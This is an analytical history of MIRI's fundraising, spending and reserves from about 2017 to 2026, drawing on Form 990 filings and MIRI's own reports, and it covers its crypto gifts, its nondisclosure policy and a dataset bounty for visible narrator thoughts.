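An advantage of the rule is that donors can check the sums. But it estimates what a charity can afford permanently from one year's income, and one anonymous person had given almost a quarter of the $4.3 million. MIRI also held about eighteen months of reserves, which gave it some protection against a bad year.

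The fundraiser brought in $946,981, which MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* later corrected to $951,817 from 348 donors. Only about 6% came in cryptocurrency, whose price had fallen sharply. Matching programs, which accounted for about 37% of the total, helped make up for this. The poker players' new drive matched $229,000 of gifts to MIRI. Facebook offered $7 million to match gifts to charities on one day in November, and the money ran out within 16 seconds. By then, 11 MIRI donors had made 20 donations worth $40,072.

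MIRI did especially well in a smaller contest run by WeTrust, a cryptocurrency company. WeTrust divided the matching money using a formula based on work by Glen Weyl, Zoë Hitzig and Buterin, which gives heavy weight to the number of separate donors as well as the total given. MIRI drew 64 qualifying donations and received more than 91% of the matching money. The runner-up, the Lupus Foundation, drew 22 donations. MIRI had fewer donors than large charities do, but many of them owned ether and enjoyed working out the formula.

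### Forecasts, spending and hiring

The Form 990 figures from ProPublica show how far spending ran ahead of MIRI's forecasts:

| Year | Forecast of spending | Expenses | Revenue | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million (made in 2016) | $2,123,167 | $5,937,897 | $7,646,931 |
| 2018 | $2.8 million (December 2017) | $3,660,550 | $5,708,399 | $8,905,891 |
| 2019 | $3.5 million (December 2017), then $4.8 million (November 2018) | $6,050,067 | $4,756,765 | $8,620,818 |

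The 2018 expenses are a little lower than MIRI's own figure because accountants spread the cost of renovating an office over several years. In 2019 MIRI spent $1.29 million more than it took in, but its net assets fell by less than $300,000, probably because investments or cryptocurrency it still held rose in value.

The 2017 forecast was accurate partly by chance, because two departures held down the growth of the research team. Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff joined the team full time that year, but Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor left, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). In December, Bourgon expected the year's total to be only $1.9 million.

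The later forecasts were much too low. Spending in 2019 was 26% above the November 2018 estimate and more than $500,000 above the top of its range. Bourgon raised his estimate early in 2019, but only internally.

Hiring went closer to plan. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff, one of them on a six-month trial. A ninth, Seraphina Nix, was due to start in February and would bring the research team to 20, according to MIRI (2019). The newest arrivals included Evan Hubinger, a former OpenAI intern and co-author of an influential paper on how trained AI systems might acquire goals of their own, and Jeremy Schlatter, a former engineer at Google and OpenAI. Earlier that year Bourgon had predicted six to eight hires, so by then he had a good sense of how many people MIRI could hire through its workshops.

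MIRI hired slightly fewer people than it had planned in 2017, but spent over 70% more in 2019 than it had expected that plan to cost. Higher pay explains part of the difference. Salaries outside the top officers rose from $864,521 in 2017 to $2,795,034 in 2019, while the research team did not quite double. Workshops and office space also took up more of the budget. These may all have been good uses of money, but adding a researcher cost much more than donors were told at the start.

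### The 2019 shortfall

MIRI asked for $1 million in December 2019. It planned to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 and to hire around ten more researchers by the end of 2021. It raised $601,120 from at least 259 donors, and only two gifts were above $50,000.

The $400,000 shortfall equaled about three weeks of spending at the 2020 budget, and MIRI said it could still pursue most of its growth plans. It started the year with enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years, slightly less than the 1.25 to 1.5 years it had hoped for. The shortfall was more worrying as a sign of what donors thought. Open Philanthropy gave about $2.8 million in 2019, by a rough count of its grant payments, and all other donors gave about $1.7 million, down from about $3.7 million in 2018.

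Colm Ó Riain, MIRI's head of growth, offered eight possible causes in MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* and did not try to rank them:

- Cryptocurrency, and ether in particular, was worth far less than in 2017, and some donors were waiting for the price to recover.
- Some donors disagreed with MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private, or could not judge the research without seeing it.
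- Changes to US tax law had led some people to give at different times or in different amounts.
- MIRI took part in one outside matching campaign where donors' choices made a difference, compared with three in 2018.
- Its budget had grown so much that an extra donation might seem to do less good.
- One to four large donors had a strong effect on each year's total, and many of them gave only once or occasionally.
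- Some supporters who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate had moved into charitable work themselves.
- MIRI had encouraged people to give sooner rather than later, so some had probably given in 2017 and 2018 instead.

Cryptocurrency explains much of the fall in the winter fundraiser's total from 2017 to 2019, but little of the fall from 2018, when it supplied only about $57,000. Matching explains more of the fall from 2018, because without matching money the 2018 fundraiser raised about $600,000, nearly the same as the whole 2019 total. Ordinary giving during the fundraiser therefore seems to have held up fairly well, and most of the year's decline came from a drop in large gifts and grants outside it. The Canadian investor's gift and the Long-Term Future Fund's grant had together added $1.5 million in 2018.

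### Nondisclosure and the donors

MIRI announced a policy of "nondisclosed by default" research a few days before the 2018 fundraiser. It would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit.

One of Soares's reasons was that ideas for making AI easier to understand and control might also help people build more powerful AI, and nobody could reliably tell in advance which ideas would. He thought MIRI's work could turn out to be like either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, lets programmers keep track of errors but does not make computers faster. Soares thought that if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should spread them widely. Probability theory, however, was central to how people discovered machine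 learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it.

This worry was also slowing the research down. Soares and some colleagues had noticed themselves avoiding lines of thought whose dangers they had not yet considered. Researchers reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

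He also thought outsiders were losing little, because few machine learning researchers used MIRI's theories. Explaining half-finished ideas also took time. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were far less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

Soares expected the secrecy policy to make fundraising harder, because donors would see less of the work. MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of drawbacks like this. It seemed workable in 2018 partly because the large gifts of 2017 had helped make money less scarce.

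Several donors told Ó Riain that they objected to the policy or could not evaluate MIRI under it. He noted that a 2019 outside review of AI safety research had prominently raised the same concerns. The reviewer had donated to MIRI for many years but stopped that year, mainly because of the lack of disclosure. The reviewer accepted that some research might need to be secret and did not want charities to publish dangerous ideas just to win funding, but argued that donors could not tell a group that was withholding its results from one that had produced nothing.

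Most donors had never been able to judge MIRI's mathematics themselves, but they could rely on the judgment of people who understood it. Open Philanthropy's large 2017 grant had followed from one expert's praise for a published paper, and outside experts could not evaluate work that MIRI kept private.

MIRI's reports on its own progress became less informative too. The researcher Scott Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas of agent foundations in 2018, and he later scored its public results against those predictions. The results fell short in three areas and matched the predictions in two. More of the year's research had stayed private than he expected, so the scores were a poor measure of MIRI's overall progress, and MIRI decided not to make predictions for 2019.

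Donors still had Soares's own account in the 2019 appeal, which asked for $1 million. He reported steady progress but admitted that it had been slower than he expected, and that he was disappointed by how long he had spent clearing up his own confusions. He expected more exciting results "reasonably soon". His frankness makes the account more believable, but he gave donors no results they could use to check it.

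## The failed research push, the 2021 windfall and the spending of reserves

MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, more than in any other year up to 2025. That December, Soares told donors that the research behind the expansion had mostly failed. Five months later, two cryptocurrency gifts brought in almost $20 million, and MIRI did not hold another fundraiser until the end of 2025.

### The 2020 strategy update

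In March 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic, MIRI moved most of its operations from Berkeley to more rural areas. Bourgon acquired a country residence for staff who wanted to avoid cities, and many researchers spent the year living and working together in quarantine groups. Bourgon had forecast spending of $6.4 million to $7.4 million, with a best guess of $6.8 million. By December, MIRI (2020) expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, mostly because of staff relocation and precautions against the virus. The final figure on its Form 990 was $7,715,556, 13% above the best guess.

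Soares now wrote that the 2017 research directions, the mostly private projects for which MIRI had hired engineers, had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep it as their main focus. He had hoped it would lead to a new way of building AI that people could reliably align, without gradient descent, the trial-and-error adjustment that produces modern neural networks. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that the work was slow, and he thought it might not be finished before someone built very advanced AI.

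MIRI's leaders had not become more hopeful about other groups' approaches, so they had no obvious replacement for the failed research. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old projects, and others looked for new ones. Kmett, MIRI's best-paid engineer, earned $599,902 in 2021 but is not among the top earners on the 2022 filing, according to ProPublica.

A year earlier, Soares had reported steady progress and MIRI had asked for $1 million to keep growing. Donors now learned that the work had failed, though the nondisclosure policy had kept them from seeing most of it. They had some reason to believe the admission, since it weakened MIRI's case for more money. MIRI decided not to hold a winter fundraiser and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

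It could afford to wait. MIRI listed its 2020 support as:

- $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, most of it from the $7.7 million grant awarded that year
- $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- about $1.1 million from everyone else

These add up to about $6.4 million. The Form 990 lists $7.6 million in contributions. The difference may be due to gifts that arrived late in December or to differences in accounting.

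The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants for a few wealthy donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, who had both given to MIRI years before. Several recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization, and the donors decide how far to trust each recommender. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) says the system is designed so that one enthusiastic recommender can win a group money even if the others are lukewarm. This suits a group like MIRI, which tends to divide opinion. In the second half of 2020, the process led to a grant from Tallinn to MIRI of $543,000, which MIRI reported as $563,000.

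MIRI expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, and warned that its strategy was more likely than usual to change. It spent $6.8 million, so its forecast was more accurate than those of the three previous years.

### The two gifts of May 2021

The larger gift came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had given MIRI $1.01 million in 2017. This time the investor gave 3,001 MKR. Holders of MKR vote on how to run MakerDAO, a project on the Ethereum network that issues a currency designed to keep a stable value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The donor became MIRI's largest supporter ever, slightly ahead of Open Philanthropy. (MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page dates this donor's earlier gift to 2018, possibly through confusion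 with the Canadian investor who gave that year.)

It was a time-restricted gift, meaning that MIRI could spend only a set amount of it each year:

| Year | Most MIRI could spend from the gift | Still locked at year end | Allowance as a share of the year's expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,500,000 | $13,092,829 | 37% |
| 2022 | $2,500,000 | $10,592,829 | 47% |
| 2023 | $2,500,000 | $8,092,829 | 36% |
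| 2024 | $2,500,000 | $5,592,829 | 38% |
| 2025 | $5,592,829 | None | About 79% |

The limits stopped MIRI from spending the whole gift on another rapid expansion, but they probably made little difference, because MIRI always had several million dollars of other reserves and chose not to spend those quickly either.

The day before MIRI announced this gift, Vitalik Buterin unexpectedly gave MIRI 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159. The two gifts totaled $19.97 million, about 77% of MIRI's $25.8 million in contributions for 2021. The MKR made up about 61% of contributions and the ether about 17%. If Open Philanthropy gave as much as it had in 2020, it supplied most of the remaining $5.8 million.

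Buterin's gift was a small part of a much larger giveaway. The makers of several joke cryptocurrencies, many named after dogs, had sent him huge amounts of their tokens for publicity, apparently assuming he would never sell. He sold some for 15,719 ether, worth about $63 million, and then gave more than 16,000 ether to charities, according to Fight Aging!'s *Vitalik Buterin Donates More than $2 Million to the Methuselah Foundation*. GiveWell received 13,292 ether. The Methuselah Foundation, which works on extending human life, received 1,000 ether and some of the joke tokens.

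He gave far more to a COVID-19 relief fund in India. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* that he had sent the fund over 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and other tokens, worth an estimated $1.2 billion. On these figures, MIRI received about 6% of the ether and well under 1% of the total value.

MIRI was fortunate to get ether rather than joke tokens. The joke tokens fell by 30% to 65% as Buterin moved them, according to The Moscow Times' *World’s Youngest Crypto Billionaire Vitalik Buterin Donates $1Bln to Virus-Hit India* (2021), which cited Forbes. The Indian fund sold its Shiba Inu coins for a little over $400 million, according to Gfinity Esports' *Here's How Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Charity Donation Has Been Spent So Far*. Ether had a much bigger market, so selling 1,050 coins would hardly have moved the price.

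### The search for a campus

When the gifts arrived, MIRI was already considering a large purchase. Its staff had talked for years about leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because of the cost of housing, and many researchers had found they worked better in the quiet of the pandemic retreats. In spring 2021 MIRI was looking for a campus of at least 20 acres, and ideally more than 50, close to nature but within driving distance of a city.

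Staff spent hundreds of hours on the search and narrowed it to about 30 parts of the United States. The two favorites were near Bellingham, Washington, and Peekskill, New York. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, objected that both were too far from major cities, which would seriously hurt hiring, especially of people whose partners also needed jobs.

On June 28 the board member Blake Borgeson, who had led the search, announced that MIRI would stay. MIRI was too unsure of its strategy to make a costly move based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. Peekskill also had a high rate of Lyme disease, and Bellingham seemed isolated and dark in winter. Borgeson did not mention a lack of money, and MIRI had just received enough for a campus.

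### The $1.2 million bounty

In November 2021 Soares announced that MIRI was offering $1.2 million for a collection of stories written like text adventure games, in which a player types an action and a narrator describes what happens next (MIRI, 2021). Before each passage, the author would note what the narrator was thinking, such as which character knew a secret or where the plot needed more tension.

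MIRI wanted to train a language model on these stories to write out its thoughts before the next passage. People could then read the thoughts to predict where the story was going, or edit them and check that the story changed accordingly. Soares had little hope for plans to make AI safe by reading its thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about how well such methods worked.

MIRI would pay $20,000 for each of the first ten stories that met its standard, and $1 million for the next hundred. Yudkowsky or people he chose would decide which stories qualified. Each story would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and take a skilled author around two months. MIRI guessed that a hundred would take 20 years of writing in all, so the $1 million came to $50,000 per year of an author's work. The organizer's reward also had to come out of that money. MIRI also offered office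 space, advice and some money up front.

The bounty was partly a way to recruit managers. MIRI had tried to run the project privately in mid-2021, but work had gone too slowly. Soares wrote that the capacity to carry out projects like this was "the current limiting bottleneck on MIRI". He wanted someone who could understand the point of an idea, hire writers and run the work without constant supervision, and said MIRI would probably offer such a person a job. A more basic problem was that he knew of no plan for a good future with AI that he thought had much hope of success.

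By late 2021 MIRI had plenty of money. The full bounty would have cost only about 4% of its net assets. MIRI was short of people, as it had been when Soares took over, but this time it lacked people who could lead.

The project attracted writers but produced no large dataset. In January 2022 MIRI accepted its first partial story, which was 266 steps long. It withdrew the $20,000 prizes in March 2023 and paid $10 per step for new stories, half the earlier rate. That October, MIRI stopped recruiting writers.

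MIRI shut the project down in May 2024. It had hoped for a useful dataset and for a new leader who could build an organization around it, but "Neither hope played out", according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). AI had advanced by then, so a dataset that would have helped in 2022 was not necessarily worth finishing in 2024.

### Living on reserves

ProPublica has the Form 990 figures for these years:

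| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | $23,759,962 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | $19,657,902 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 |

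At the end of 2021 MIRI had enough in reserve to cover more than four years of spending at that year's rate, or more than two years without the locked part of the MKR gift. From 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7 million and took in $5.3 million, including $3.4 million in contributions. Contributions covered less than a fifth of its costs, and reserves covered most of the rest.

Net assets fell by $14.4 million over the same period, about $1 million more than the gap between revenue and expenses. MIRI kept most of its reserves in US and foreign stocks and bonds. In 2022, its net assets fell by $2.4 million more than its deficit, most likely because those investments lost value, and later gains offset only part of this.

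MIRI asked for little money in these years. It had begun to scale back its research in late 2020, and it spent 2021 and 2022 reconsidering its strategy. In 2023 it shifted its main work to warning the public and policymakers about advanced AI and arguing for an international halt to its development. Spending rose again as it hired for this work. Yudkowsky's pay also rose, from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023, and Soares's rose from $166,575 to $206,615.

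MIRI cancelled a fundraiser planned for 2024. It projected year-end reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, partly because the stock market had done well. It still invited donations because it did not know how many people who had funded mathematical research would fund communications and policy work. On the EA Forum, one reader complained that MIRI's post gave hardly any details of what it had done that year. A member of the communications team agreed and said that much of the year had gone into hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing projects to be announced later. They also thought it reasonable for donors to wait for a proper appeal.

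### When Soares stopped being executive director

Soares continued to run MIRI after his title in its tax filings changed from executive director for 2020 to president from 2021. The 2021 and 2022 filings list no other chief executive, and Bourgon is still listed as chief operating officer and treasurer. The title of president was probably a legal one that came with Soares's seat on the board.

Bourgon took over from Soares in 2023. MIRI tried out the change in February, made it official in June and announced it in October. Soares had led MIRI since June 2015, though Bourgon had done much of the day-to-day management throughout. MIRI says Bourgon became chief executive officer rather than executive director because he was not on the board. Soares became president and kept a role in strategy.

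Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Growing public awareness of AI had opened new political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them. Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon also disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund the work they preferred.

### The 2025 fundraiser and the gifts of 2026

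MIRI's first fundraiser in six years opened in December 2025, a few months after Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book was a bestseller but had cost MIRI much more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI (2025) expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left. It planned on a budget of about $8 million for 2026 and wanted two years in reserve:

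- Two years at $8 million = $16 million
- $16 million − $10 million in hand = a target of $6 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations. Unlike the matches MIRI had given up in 2015, this one really depended on other donors, because MIRI would get only as much of the grant as they matched.

In a comment on the EA Forum copy of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the past several years. The reader accepted that some work might be too dangerous to describe, but suggested that MIRI could at least give the hours spent and the general type of project. The reader thought secrecy might work with a few large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public.

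The drive raised $3,402,437, or 57% of the target. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million of this, more than two-thirds of it on or after December 25. New donors slightly outnumbered returning ones but gave only 38% of the money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls it the largest fundraiser in MIRI's history. That is true if the match is included, but excluding the match, donors gave less than in December 2017, when cryptocurrency prices were high.

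MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 looking for more money. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz had already paid for much of MIRI's growth through Open Philanthropy, but this gift was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI. The two gifts and the rest of the fundraiser came to $16.3 million, which roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Together with the $10 million MIRI had expected to have left, this money would cover more than three years at the 2026 budget.

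Soares was still MIRI's president in October 2026, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). By then MIRI had started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and was giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book.
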